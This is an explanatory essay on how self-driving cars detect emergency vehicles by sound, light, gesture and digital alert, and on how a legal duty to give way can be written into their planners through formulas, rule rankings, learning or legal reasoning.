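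*Enhancing Road Safety with AI-Powered System for Effective Detection and Localization* (Banchero, Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one microphone at each corner of a car. Its software analyses the last four seconds of sound and updates every second. In tests with a siren played through a megaphone up to 50 metres away, the system missed no sirens (100% recall), and 92% of its alarms were real (92% precision). Some of the false alarms came from sirens that had just stopped but were still in the four-second recording. These would do little harm on the road.

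The estimated direction was wrong by 10.3° on average. At 50 metres, that is a sideways error of about nine metres, or roughly three lanes. This is accurate enough to tell whether a siren is ahead or behind, but not which lane the ambulance is in.

These results come from an open car park and a stationary car. On a city street, a siren's sound also bounces off buildings, and if a corner blocks the direct path, the loudest sound may come from a wall on the wrong side. *An auditory-visual cooperative perception method for honking vehicle localization* (Yuan, Kang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the inaccuracy of systems for locating car horns to echoes and background noise. Banchero and colleagues' abstract also reports 97.5% detection accuracy in "real-world measurements", but that figure is for horn clips from a public sound library.

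A moving car adds wind and tyre noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AcousticBEV*, drove around Delft at up to 50 km/h with 32 microphones on the roof and tried to locate ordinary vehicles by sound alone. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 45% to 48% for placing a vehicle within five metres and 5° of its true position. A siren is far louder than a passing car, so it should be easier to locate. The car's own body also blocks sound from some directions. Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, corrected for this by popping about a dozen balloons around a car with eight microphones. The car could then track a moving sound to within a few degrees.

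Waymo has worked on siren detection for a decade. Its *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* (2017) describes a day and night of tests with police and fire crews in Chandler, Arizona. The cars recorded emergency vehicles at many speeds, distances and angles to build a training library. IBTimes UK reported the company's claim that its new vans could hear "twice as far" as the previous generation. VentureBeat's *How Waymo is training self-driving vehicles to detect emergency vehicles* reported that Waymo wanted the cars to tell a siren behind from one ahead because they call for different responses. Zoox has a patent on finding a siren's direction with several microphones, and Bosch and the German research institute Fraunhofer also have siren projects. But *Acoustic Event Detection in Vehicles* describes Waymo as one of the few exceptions in an industry that relies on cameras,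 radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

### Seeing the lights

Crews sometimes drive at night with their lights on and the siren off, so a car also has to recognise the lights. *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for lit blue lamps instead of whole vehicles, because ambulances and police cars can look different even in neighbouring towns. The researchers labelled 3,049 images from videos of European emergency vehicles and used four wide-angle cameras to cover every side of the car. The detector reached 94.7% accuracy and 94.1% recall on the test images, and in field tests it detected lights up to 70 metres away. California's law on giving way refers to a red light, so a detector trained only on blue ones would need new data there.

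A flashing light is dark for part of each cycle, so some of a camera's brief exposures will show it as off. *FlashLightNet*, a study of flashing traffic lights, points out that software processing one frame at a time cannot distinguish a flashing signal from any other brief disturbance. The software has to compare frames over at least one full cycle, which takes about three-quarters of a second for a light that flashes 1.3 times a second.

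Emergency lights can also stop a camera system from detecting the vehicle that carries them. In *PaniCar*, a study by Ben-Gurion University, the University of California, Irvine and Fujitsu, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) looked for a technical reason why Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes. They filmed a car with emergency lights on its roof, using the cameras of seven driver-assistance products: a Tesla Model 3, a system from an unnamed manufacturer and five cheaper devices. They then ran four widely used object detectors on the footage.

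A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the driving software ignores objects below some threshold. The detectors recognised the car with steady scores above 0.9 when the lights were off, but when they were on, the scores rose and fell with the flashing and dropped below 0.4. In one pair of frames from the Tesla's camera, the score went from 0.98 to 0.03. The effect was worst in the dark and varied across the 14 flash patterns. One detector scored below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames with red and blue lights, but was barely affected by blue lights alone. Tracking software, which links detections from frame to frame, did not make up for the missed detections.

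Feldman and colleagues also built a partial fix that removes the glare from each image, runs a detector retrained on night scenes with artificial flashes, and keeps anything the original detector found. Average confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.71 for one detector and from 0.63 to 0.81 for another.

The researchers did not have access to Tesla's own detector, so their experiment cannot establish what caused the crashes. It also applies less to a Waymo, which has lidar and radar as well as cameras. Glare doesn't hide a fire engine from lidar, but it might still obscure a firefighter's arm signals, which the car needs its cameras to interpret.

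### What kind of vehicle is it, and is it coming closer?

The duty to give way is the same for every emergency vehicle, but a fire engine needs a wider gap than a police car. In *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation*, John and Dabaja (2026) trained a small model to sort ten-second video clips into three kinds of emergency vehicle and ordinary road scenes. This table shows its accuracy on 281 test clips, where guessing would score 25%.

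| Clip shows | Sound only | Video only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 34.4% | 34.4% | 63.9% |
| Fire engine | 65.7% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Police car | 64.9% | 54.1% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary road | 56.6% | 56.6% | 65.8% |
| **All clips** | **56.2%** | **51.6%** | **66.6%** |

Ambulances were the hardest to recognise because they look like large white vans and their sirens resemble those of fire engines. Using sound and video together nearly doubled the score for ambulances but lowered it for fire engines, so an extra sensor doesn't always help. The model received only one image per second, 64 pixels across, and was trained on about 2,500 clips. A robotaxi company with better cameras and years of recordings should get much better results.

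The car also has to determine whether the emergency vehicle is approaching or parked at a scene. Pitch is hard to use for this because a wailing siren's wide sweep hides the small rise caused by the vehicle's approach. At 50 km/h, a 1,000-hertz tone reaches a stationary car at only about 1,042 hertz. Banchero and colleagues instead estimated distance from the balance of high and low tones, and sorted sirens into near, medium and far with 82% accuracy. Repeating the estimate every second can show whether the siren is getting closer.

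Once an emergency vehicle is in view, the software can follow its position and predict its path. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions in simulated traffic where an emergency vehicle ran red lights, passed stop signs and squeezed between queues. Seven trained models predicted every vehicle's position over the next five seconds. The best was off by 1.88 metres on average, worse than the 1.44 metres from assuming that each vehicle would keep its current speed and direction. The models had learned from ordinary traffic and had no extra training for this test, which probably explains some of the gap.

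The same study found that lidar-based detectors did worst when cars were pulling aside to make way, scoring about 0.42 out of 1, compared with 0.62 when the emergency vehicle crossed a red light. Each situation appeared only once in the test, but cars that are close together and at odd angles may be harder to tell apart. If so, a robotaxi would detect other cars least reliably when it most needs to find a gap between them.

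More training data can help. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a simulated car learned to move out of the way of an emergency vehicle approaching fast from behind on a highway, but only after its developers enlarged the training set. Earlier models had failed because they had too little data or no rear-facing cameras.

### Reading an officer's hands

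To follow a hand signal, the software has to find the person, judge whether they have authority, track their arm movements and match them to a command. Many systems represent the body as a moving skeleton of joints, because official police signals depend mostly on the upper body. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), a system for recognising Chinese traffic police signals, notes that earlier results are hard to compare because researchers used different versions of the data and different test rules.

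Good data on police gestures is scarce. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found only one public set. It has 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating eight Chinese police signals. The labels deliberately start late to give software more time to decide, so a model trained on them may learn to respond late. The survey missed at least one other collection, which contains 250 recordings of body-joint positions but no video.

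A vision-language model answers written questions about images or video. It might understand a wave without special training because it has learned from so many pictures of people. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested three models on eight short clips of one actor signalling in front of a white wall, one or two metres from the camera. The models' F1 scores for naming the gesture ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 for human experts. Real officers may be harder to read because they may stand further away, in the dark or the rain, with other people moving behind them.

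But eight clips is a small test, and the models were small ones from 2025 or earlier that could run on a single graphics card. Current models are far stronger and may interpret such clips correctly. A robotaxi would need that ability in a model fast enough to respond while the officer is still signalling.

Working out whom a gesture is for is also hard. An officer may hold up one palm to stop the robotaxi while waving a bus through with the other hand, and a car that reads only the waving arm will drive into the bus's path. Bossen and colleagues included two gestures of this kind, but asked the models to report only the part meant for the car. An officer on a motorcycle may have just one hand free, and software that has labelled rider and motorcycle together as a motorcyclist might not check the arm for a signal.

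Bossen and colleagues also note that when an officer waves traffic forward at a green light, software trained on human driving cannot determine whether the driver responded to the officer or the light. Because traffic lights are much more common than officers directing traffic, the software may learn to follow the light instead of the officer. This could partly explain why Austin's police find that the cars obey lights more readily than officers, but Waymo has not published enough about its training for anyone to check.

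Waymo (2024) said that its cars could respond in real time to first responders' hand signals and directions, and that their detection of sirens and emergency vehicles was "advanced". TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, confirmed that Waymo's first responder program was consistent with industry standards. Both statements are weaker evidence than a measured success rate would be. In April 2026, Austin's police were still reporting that driverless cars had trouble with people directing traffic.

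### Cones, flares, hoses, smoke and tape

At a fire, the siren may be off and the officers out of sight, so the car has to infer what is happening from hoses, smoke and cordon tape, which are all hard for its sensors to identify. An empty hose lies almost flat and could look like a crack or a shadow. Smoke can scatter laser light and look like a solid object, but a system trained to ignore steam from a manhole might ignore smoke too. Tape is so thin that few laser pulses hit it.

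A single object is also ambiguous. Cones, for example, usually mean roadworks. But a car can combine several weak clues. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an emergency crew is at work on one block in every 1,000. Cones are 20 times as likely on such a block as elsewhere, so seeing them changes the odds that a crew is there from about 1,000 to 1 against to 50 to 1 against. A stationary fire engine with its lights on is 200 times as likely there, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour. A hose across the road is 50 times as likely, which makes them 200 to 1 in favour. This method overstates the certainty if the clues tend to appear together, as an engine and its hose do, but the example shows why a car should start to act differently before it has identified every object.

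The research above offers little help with these objects. Its sound, light and gesture datasets do not label hoses or tape, and all seven situations in Zhu and colleagues' simulation involve a moving emergency vehicle, not a fire scene. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) adds that the software cars use to sense their surroundings mostly leaves out sirens from hidden vehicles and people shouting warnings. In January 2023, a Cruise car kept rolling towards hoses when a San Francisco firefighter shouted at it.

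### Sending the car a message

An emergency vehicle can also send a digital alert, so the car does not have to recognise it. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, tested such alerts on 80 people in a driving simulator. The alert came 18 seconds before an ambulance caught up, which at the speeds in the test put the ambulance about 225 metres behind, over three times the range of the blue-light detector. A digital alert also works around corners and in heavy rain.

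The system sends alerts to cars on the ambulance's most probable route, so if the ambulance turns off, the cars ahead get a false alarm. People soon lose trust in such a system. Drivers whose first alert was false held up the next ambulance by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first alert was real. A false alarm won't make a robotaxi slower to respond to the next alert, but the car would pull over unnecessarily, which would annoy passengers and other drivers. Engineers could make it wait until it also detects a siren, but that would lose much of the early warning.

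Coverage is another limit, because an alert helps only if the emergency vehicle can send it and the car can receive it. A robotaxi would still have to recognise an older ambulance or a police car from a town that hasn't joined the alert system. Alerts can also arrive late, and an ambulance travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres for every second of delay. A power cut or an overloaded phone network could stop alerts during the kind of disaster when crews need them most.

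Dispatchers can send the location of an incident instead, as San Francisco and Austin already do. A robotaxi can then avoid a fire that none of its sensors could detect. But the message doesn't include the streets the engines will use, and it helps only if the company acts on it quickly. The city and Waymo disagree about whether Waymo did so in the case of the Austin shooting.

### Knowing what the crew needs

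Even a car that detects sirens perfectly may fail to identify what the crew needs. An ambulance driving to a call needs a clear lane, but once it parks, the paramedics need space behind it to load a stretcher. A fire engine may need the hydrant, the kerb in front of a building or the whole street. If the companies' accounts are right, a better siren detector would not have helped the fire engine that a Cruise car blocked in April 2022 or the ambulance on Nueces Street.

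Vision-language models might help here, because their training data includes a lot of general information about what ambulances and fire crews do. *ScenePilot-4K* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found that current models describe driving scenes well but are much weaker at judging geometry and planning movements. A model might correctly report that a fire engine is trying to get past but misjudge whether the gap is wide enough.

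Zhu and colleagues had five such models label 105 simulated videos as normal, a near miss or a collision. The videos were filmed from an emergency vehicle. The published results are percentages, from which readers can work out how many videos of each kind the models identified.

| Model | Normal (74 videos) | Near miss (25) | Collision (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5-8B | 49 | 0 | 3 |
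| Blaifa-InternVL3.5-8B | 32 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 9 | 19 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Llama3-8B | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Qwen had the highest accuracy, 70%, but only because it labelled every video normal. MiniCPM found three of the six collisions, but it labelled 48 videos as collisions to do so. These are small models that anyone can download, and larger ones may do better. The videos are computer-generated and don't show a robotaxi's view.

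Even a perfect score would not show that a model can identify what a crew needs, because the test covers only danger. A more useful test would use footage of robotaxis' encounters with real crews. The model would have to identify where the fire engine needs to stop, whether the robotaxi is in its way, and which of the people waving is signalling to the car. Firefighters could mark the answers. Choosing how the car should move would still need to be tested separately.

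## How can a duty to give way be written into a driving system?

Suppose a robotaxi is first in line at a red light on a one-lane street, with parked cars along both kerbs. An ambulance comes up behind with its lights and siren on, and the light will stay red for another 40 seconds. The robotaxi has recognised the ambulance but has no room to follow California's rule, which is to pull over to the right and stop. Many human drivers would check the crossing, edge over the stop line and pull in beyond the last parked car to let the ambulance pass.

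Engineers have four main methods for making a car give way. They can write the duty as a logical formula, rank it against other rules, train the car on recorded driving, or let software reason about the law as the car drives. A real system may combine several of these.

### Writing the duty as a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Once a rule is written in this notation, software can check any planned or recorded drive against it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys efforts to write traffic rules this way. For example, Maierhofer and colleagues translated German motorway rules into temporal logic and later did the same for right of way at urban intersections.

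Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, used language models to translate much of Virginia's driving code, including its law on emergency vehicles. That law tells drivers to move to the nearest edge of the road, clear of any intersection, "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". They must stay there until the vehicle has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. With shorter labels, the formula is

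G((A ∧ ¬O) → F(S ∧ ((S U P) ∨ G S)))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment from now until the drive ends |
| F | At some moment from now until the drive ends |
| U | The first statement stays true until the second becomes true |
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | And, or, not |
| → | If the first statement is true, so is the second |
| A | An emergency vehicle is approaching with its lights and siren on |
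| O | An officer is directing traffic |
| S | The car is stopped, outside any junction, on the shoulder or in the rightmost lane |
| P | A is no longer true, or an officer is directing traffic |

Under this formula, whenever an emergency vehicle approaches and no officer is directing traffic, the car must at some point stop at the side of the road and stay there until the emergency vehicle has gone or an officer takes over. The last part of the formula, G S, covers a drive that ends while the car is still waiting.

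The formula has the same structure as the law but is far too lenient. It translates "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit" as F, which sets no deadline. A robotaxi could ignore the siren and still satisfy the formula 20 minutes later by stopping at the kerb to let its passenger out. The formula also fails in the red-light case. It replaces the edge of the road with the shoulder or the rightmost lane, and on a one-lane street the only lane is also the rightmost, so the robotaxi satisfies the formula by staying where it is, in front of the ambulance.

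Saha and colleagues' check would probably miss both faults. For each law, they took one short sequence of events that broke the formula and asked people whether it also broke the law. Of 106 formulas, 89 passed. The check can catch a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that permits something illegal, and they acknowledge that it is only a first test.

They also found that the translations often lacked the necessary vocabulary. A language model had drawn up the 352 basic statements, such as "the car is stopped", used to build the formulas. The formulas often left out a distance or speed when none of these statements covered it. Legal text is also hard to interpret consistently. When four language-model translators worked independently, their formulas had the same meaning for 87% of a set of short robot instructions but only 25% of the Virginia laws.

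Engineers could repair the emergency formula by adding numbers themselves. Signal temporal logic, a version of the notation with clock times, lets them write F[0,10], meaning "within ten seconds". They could also redefine S as "the ambulance has a clear path three metres wide". But the legislature chose neither number. Engineers would also need to define "approaching", because an ambulance on the far side of a divided road may be getting closer without needing anyone to move.

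In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". Researchers have found defensible ways to put numbers on them. For the German duty to keep a "sufficient distance", Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts and drew on court decisions and a rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. Another group measured hundreds of human lane changes to decide how far a car can drift before it interferes with neighbouring cars. Engineers could time how quickly human drivers clear a path for an emergency vehicle and use the results to set a deadline for robotaxis.

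A repaired formula would still conflict with the rule about red lights. If the car must open a path within ten seconds and must not cross the stop line, it can't obey both. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formalised rules in software to find such conflicts before they arise on the road. This would help, but someone would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

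### Ranking the rules

A rule hierarchy records which rules take priority over others. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a version used in nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance and higher scores mean worse violations.

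In the simplest case, every rule has its own place in the order. The planner compares the possible manoeuvres on the most important rule and keeps those that violate it least. If several tie, it compares them on the next rule, and so on. Engineers call this minimum-violation planning. It never excludes a manoeuvre outright, so the planner can always choose one, even when every option breaks a rule.

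Here are three manoeuvres for the robotaxi at the red light, with invented scores.

| | Stay until green | Edge over the line and aside | Drive across on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Ambulance's delay | 40 seconds | 8 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Distance past the stop line on red | 0 metres | 3 metres | 25 metres |

The choice depends on the ranking.

| Ranking, most important rule first | Manoeuvre chosen |
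|---|---|
| Collision risk, giving way, red light | Stay |
| Collision risk above 0.1%, giving way, red light | Edge over the line |
| Collision risk above 0.1%, red light, giving way | Stay |
| Giving way, collision risk, red light | Drive across |
| Delay beyond 10 seconds, collision risk, red light | Edge over the line |

The first ranking puts safety first and the ambulance second, which seems sensible but can freeze the car in place, just as a badly weighted cost function can. Staying still is slightly safer than edging forward, so the planner chooses it without ever applying the second rule. Under a strict ranking, any difference in risk, however small, outweighs any delay to the ambulance.

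The second ranking solves this by treating any collision risk up to 0.1% as zero. Staying and edging forward then tie on safety, so the planner chooses whichever delays the ambulance less. If a pedestrian steps onto the crossing and the risk of edging forward rises to 0.3%, the planner will stay.

The third ranking matches the advice of the British ambulance service that tells drivers not to break the law to make way. The fourth puts giving way first and would send the car across the intersection to save the ambulance three seconds, which almost nobody would want. The fifth also puts giving way first but ignores delays of up to ten seconds, so it leads to the same choice as the second, which shows that the thresholds can matter as much as the order.

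It also matters that the scores are graded. Censi and colleagues warn against a speed-limit rule that only records whether the car broke the limit, because when the car has to break it, such a rule doesn't favour breaking it by less. A yes-or-no rule would cause the same problem in the red-light case. All three manoeuvres delay the ambulance at least a little, so the rule would count them as equal failures to give way. Edging forward would then look worse than staying because it also crosses the line.

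Developers don't have to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules can have equal rank or no ranking between them. Suppose the engineers rank the rule against collision risk above 0.1% first and leave the other two unranked against each other. Driving across is worse than either alternative, but the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should stay or edge forward. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful freedom for developers, but this one would leave open the decision that matters to the ambulance crew.

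Giving rules equal rank brings back the problem of weights. The planner in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares manoeuvres by their worst violation among the equally ranked rules, so seconds and metres need a common scale. If each metre past the line counts as two seconds of delay, edging forward scores 8 and staying scores 40, so the car edges forward. At 15 seconds per metre, edging forward scores 45 against 40 for staying, so the car stays.

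Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that rankings can reflect human judgement. In *ScenicRules*, they formalised 19 driving rules, sorted them into groups and ranked the groups, with avoiding collisions and staying on the road near the top and comfort at the bottom. They then compared the ranking with people's choices between pairs of manoeuvres in 92 scenarios. The ranking agreed with the majority about 81% of the time, almost as often as an individual rater typically does (about 84%).

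None of the 19 rules covers giving way to an emergency vehicle, although the researchers describe their collection as the most extensive to date. Emergency vehicles appear only in an example where the car under test is an ambulance. The result therefore supports ranking as a method but does not show where this duty should rank.

Chang and colleagues also found that the best ranking varies from scene to scene. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, their default ranking placed swerving to keep a distance above holding course, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. Adjusting the order for each scenario raised agreement to 86%, though the researchers seem to have measured this on the same judgements they used for the adjustment. The wording of a rule also mattered, as checking whether only the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the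 road changed the preferred manoeuvre in 69 comparisons. Similarly, a red-light rule could apply when the front bumper crosses the line or only when the rear wheels do, and a car that edges three metres forward might break only the first version.

Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the very bottom of an existing rulebook preserves all the earlier priorities. A rule added anywhere higher may overturn them. At the bottom, a duty to give way would matter only when the other rules left options tied, so an operator that takes the duty seriously has to put it higher and then retest the rest of the car's driving.

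### Learning from human drivers

Instead of writing rules, engineers can train a neural network to reproduce recorded driving. The network may then learn behavior that nobody has written down. If the recordings show drivers edging over the line to let ambulances pass, the car might do the same.

However, emergencies are rare, and this kind of training rewards a model for matching the recordings on average. Suppose one second of driving in every 100,000 has an ambulance close behind. A model that gets all of those seconds wrong could still match 99.999% of the recordings. Developers can compensate by repeating the rare scenes during training or creating more of them in a simulator.

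In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, extra staged scenes helped a simulated car learn to move over for an emergency vehicle. The car's network imitated a program rather than human drivers, and that program follows written driving rules and can read the exact position of everything in the simulator. The test was also easier than the red-light case because it took place on a highway with a slower lane to merge into.

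The same experiment shows how imitation can go wrong. The car ran a red light in 19% of its failed runs, in one case after pedestrians had finished crossing, and the researchers suspect it had learned to respond to the wrong cue. A car trained on drivers who cross stop lines for ambulances might likewise learn to cross them whenever it sees flashing lights, including a tow truck's.

Earlier learned planners were poor at giving way of any kind. *CLEAR* (2026) lists four for comparison, which succeeded in 20% to 50% of the give-way tests in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes. Their scores are all multiples of ten, which suggests that few of the routes test this skill.

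People also disagree about what good driving is. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three people listed the acceptable actions in each of 1,768 road scenes with an unusual obstacle. Their lists differed in 21% of scenes, and their disagreements over road hazards were often about whether to continue cautiously, steer around the hazard or stop. A robotaxi in front of an ambulance has much the same options.

Researchers often remove such disagreements from their data. *DriveJudge* (2026) drops pairs of manoeuvres between which people have no clear preference, such as moving forward slowly and staying still. This makes sense in ordinary traffic, but the difference can matter a great deal when an ambulance is behind the car. Developers who clean their data this way should first check it for emergency vehicles.

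How drivers should give way also varies by country, and *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026) defines a different expected response to an emergency vehicle for each of six countries. In its examples, drivers should pull left in Britain, pull right in the United States, create a corridor in China, and move towards the left kerb in India while keeping at least 50 metres away. A model trained in Phoenix would need new examples before it drove in London.

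It is also unclear how far a company should let its cars copy human drivers who break the law. Wang and colleagues want automated cars to understand the informal norms that drivers follow, but say explicitly that they are not calling for cars to violate traffic regulations. That doesn't resolve the red-light case, where the informal norm is to cross the line. A network trained on human driving would copy whatever drivers in its data did most often, and engineers might not notice which behavior it had learned until they tested it.

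### Reasoning about the law at the time

A language model could work out what to do when the situation arises. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and colleagues in which one module finds the traffic laws that apply to the scene and a language model interprets them for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the system looks up the relevant law and the model concludes that the car must stop. The model also explains its decision in plain English. A company could adapt such a car to a new state by giving it that state's laws.

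Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or give inconsistent answers, and that engineers cannot yet formally verify them. Models have become much better since that survey, and a current one would probably interpret California's rule on sirens correctly. But the law requires two incompatible things at the red light, so even a model that read it correctly would have to judge for itself which to put first. The company would have to trust that judgement in scenes it had never tested.

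Some tests would not reveal whether these models can do this. *DriveCombo* (2026) includes a multiple-choice question about an approaching ambulance. The correct answer, based on Article 53 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, is to pull over immediately and stop. The wrong answers include speeding up to get away and ignoring the ambulance until it is within five metres. This tests whether a model knows that ambulances have priority. The question would be harder if there were no space to pull over.

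It is safer to have language models translate the law into formulas that people can inspect and correct before any car uses them, as Saha and colleagues' system does. Manas and colleagues also describe a method in which legal experts write rules in restricted English and software converts them into formulas predictably. These methods give up some flexibility, but an engineer can read the Virginia formula and see that it lacks a deadline.

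*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) takes a different approach, based on active inference, a theory of how living things choose actions. In this theory, an agent has beliefs about its situation and preferences about what it will observe. It picks the actions it expects to bring about the observations it prefers while reducing uncertainty. The paper makes these preferences depend on the legal context, so a siren could change them.

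The simulated car has four possible locations: a starting point, a decision point, the line between two lanes, and the right-hand lane. It should stay in its lane if the line is full and may cross if the line is dashed. The car mildly prefers to reach the right-hand lane in normal conditions and strongly prefers it in an emergency. It is also strongly averse to being honked at, which happens if it crosses a full line.

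The car starts with a 12.5% belief that there is an emergency. In the model, a siren sounds 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, hearing the siren once raises the belief to 50%.

The researchers ran seven conditions of ten time steps each, varying the road line and the siren. With a solid line and no siren, the car moved to the decision point and stayed there. With a solid line and a siren, it crossed despite the honking. With a dashed line, it crossed with or without a siren. When the line changed from solid to dashed partway through and there was no siren, the car waited until the line was dashed.

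The simulation shows that a siren can switch a car from one set of priorities to another without anyone programming the manoeuvre. But Constant and colleagues chose the preferences to illustrate this, so the result was expected. The simulation includes no traffic the car could hit and no ambulance with a position or a speed, and honking is the only penalty for crossing the line. The researchers describe the model as a purpose-built module that does not learn from experience. An engineer could get similar behaviour from a rulebook with two rankings, one for normal driving and one for emergencies.

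### Who decides the ranking?

Someone decides what the car does at the red light under each method, though not always openly.

| Method | Who in effect decides whether the car edges forward |
|---|---|
| Formula | Whoever defines its terms and sets its deadlines |
| Rule hierarchy | Whoever ranks the rules and sets the thresholds |
| Learning | The drivers in the recordings, and the engineers who select them |
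| Reasoning at the time | The model's developers, and whoever supplies the legal text |

One advantage of a rule hierarchy is that outsiders can read the ranking and argue about it. Censi and colleagues say that priorities should ideally come from "nation-wide regulations based on public discourse". At present, companies set their own. Waymo manager Chris Ludwick told the Wall Street Journal that road rules can conflict (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a person would. Waymo has evidently accepted that a car must sometimes break one rule to obey another. Edging over a stop line for an ambulance would apply the same principle in a more urgent case.

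Companies have interests of their own, however. In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car cannot avoid a crash, and its rulebook makes it hit an object in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle, because it would be at fault for hitting the vehicle. Many people might agree with that choice, but a company that ranks its own liability too highly will tend to keep its cars still at red lights even when they should give way, since it is easier to blame a car for crossing the stop line than for waiting behind it.

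Courts already have a standard for conduct that no rule fully describes. In Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks (1856), an English court defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable person would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable person would not. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) suggests similarly comparing an automated car's behaviour with what people would expect of a human driver. Widen and Koopman have also argued for holding a computer driver to the duty of care that a reasonable human driver owes.

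Under this standard, an operator could not excuse blocking an ambulance just by showing that its rulebook ranked obeying red lights above giving way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a document written by the defendant does not determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

The reasonable-person standard in negligence law has two serious limits. First, a negligence claim usually requires an injury and proof that the careless act caused it. Blocking an ambulance usually causes no harm that anyone can prove, so few of these cases would reach a court. Second, a court rules after the event, whereas an engineer has to choose a threshold beforehand. A court can judge a car's behaviour well by asking whether a reasonable person would have driven that way, but a planner cannot calculate a violation score from that question.

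### Testing for common sense

Tests can put the reasonable-driver standard into a form engineers can use. De Freitas and colleagues have argued for testing automated cars on common sense in everyday situations, instead of concentrating on rare dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit. The red-light case suits this approach well because testers could change one feature at a time and see whether the car responds as a competent driver would.

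| Change to the red-light case | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The ambulance has its lights and siren off | Wait for green |
| A pedestrian is on the crossing | Wait for the pedestrian, then edge forward |
| The lane to the left is empty | Stay put and leave that lane clear |
| An officer in the intersection holds up a palm | Stay behind the line |
| The ambulance turns into a side street | Stop making way |

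The first change is especially important because a car that edges over the line for every ambulance has learned to run red lights without learning when it must give way. Zhu and colleagues designed their simulator with a non-emergency setting so that, for comparison, testers can replay the same streets and traffic with the ambulance driving normally. They have not yet released scenarios that use this setting. They also mention another benchmark, HiDrive, which has scenarios about yielding to emergency vehicles at red lights.

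Testers can vary each scene automatically. Chang and colleagues describe their scenarios in a programming language that accepts ranges instead of fixed values, such as a speed of seven to ten metres per second. Software searches the ranges for combinations that make the car break a rule. When Chang and colleagues tried this on two simple driving programs, the programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the program and scenario type. They based 27 of their scenarios on collision reports from the California DMV. Blocking an ambulance rarely leads to a collision report, so testers would have to add fire department logs and dispatch records.

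Someone also has to decide which responses pass. People disagree too often for every scene to have a single correct answer, so it would be better to have a panel list all the acceptable responses, as the annotators for *CoLT-Drive* did. The panel should include ambulance drivers, who know what they need, and ordinary drivers and pedestrians, who would bear the risk if cars moved too readily. If the panel splits evenly over edging forward, either choice should pass, but a car that stays put should fail if almost everyone on the panel would edge forward.

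One objection is that no list of cases can be complete. Manas and colleagues worry about unusual situations in which several obscure rules interact, and new combinations arise on the streets every day. A company's car could pass every test on the list and still block an ambulance while making a U-turn, because nobody had thought to include a U-turn test.

The natural reply is that the list need not be complete. A company can write a general duty, such as keeping the delay to emergency vehicles as short as safety allows, and use the tests to check that the car applies it properly. The duty covers situations that nobody has listed. If a planner penalizes each second of an ambulance's delay, the penalty favors finishing a U-turn on Nueces Street even if no rule mentions U-turns. Traffic law has long worked this way, with courts applying broad duties to particular cases.

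This reply is convincing for an ambulance on the move, because a car can estimate the ambulance's delay in almost any street layout. Engineers should keep some of the tests secret, so that they measure general ability rather than preparation for the test, and should add every new type of blockage that crews report. The reply is weaker at the scene of a fire, where the general duty is to stay out of the crew's way. A car can score its plans against that duty only if it can predict where the hoses will run and the ladder truck will stand. More test cases would show how often it predicts wrongly, but until its predictions improve, it is safer to keep robotaxis away from fire scenes.

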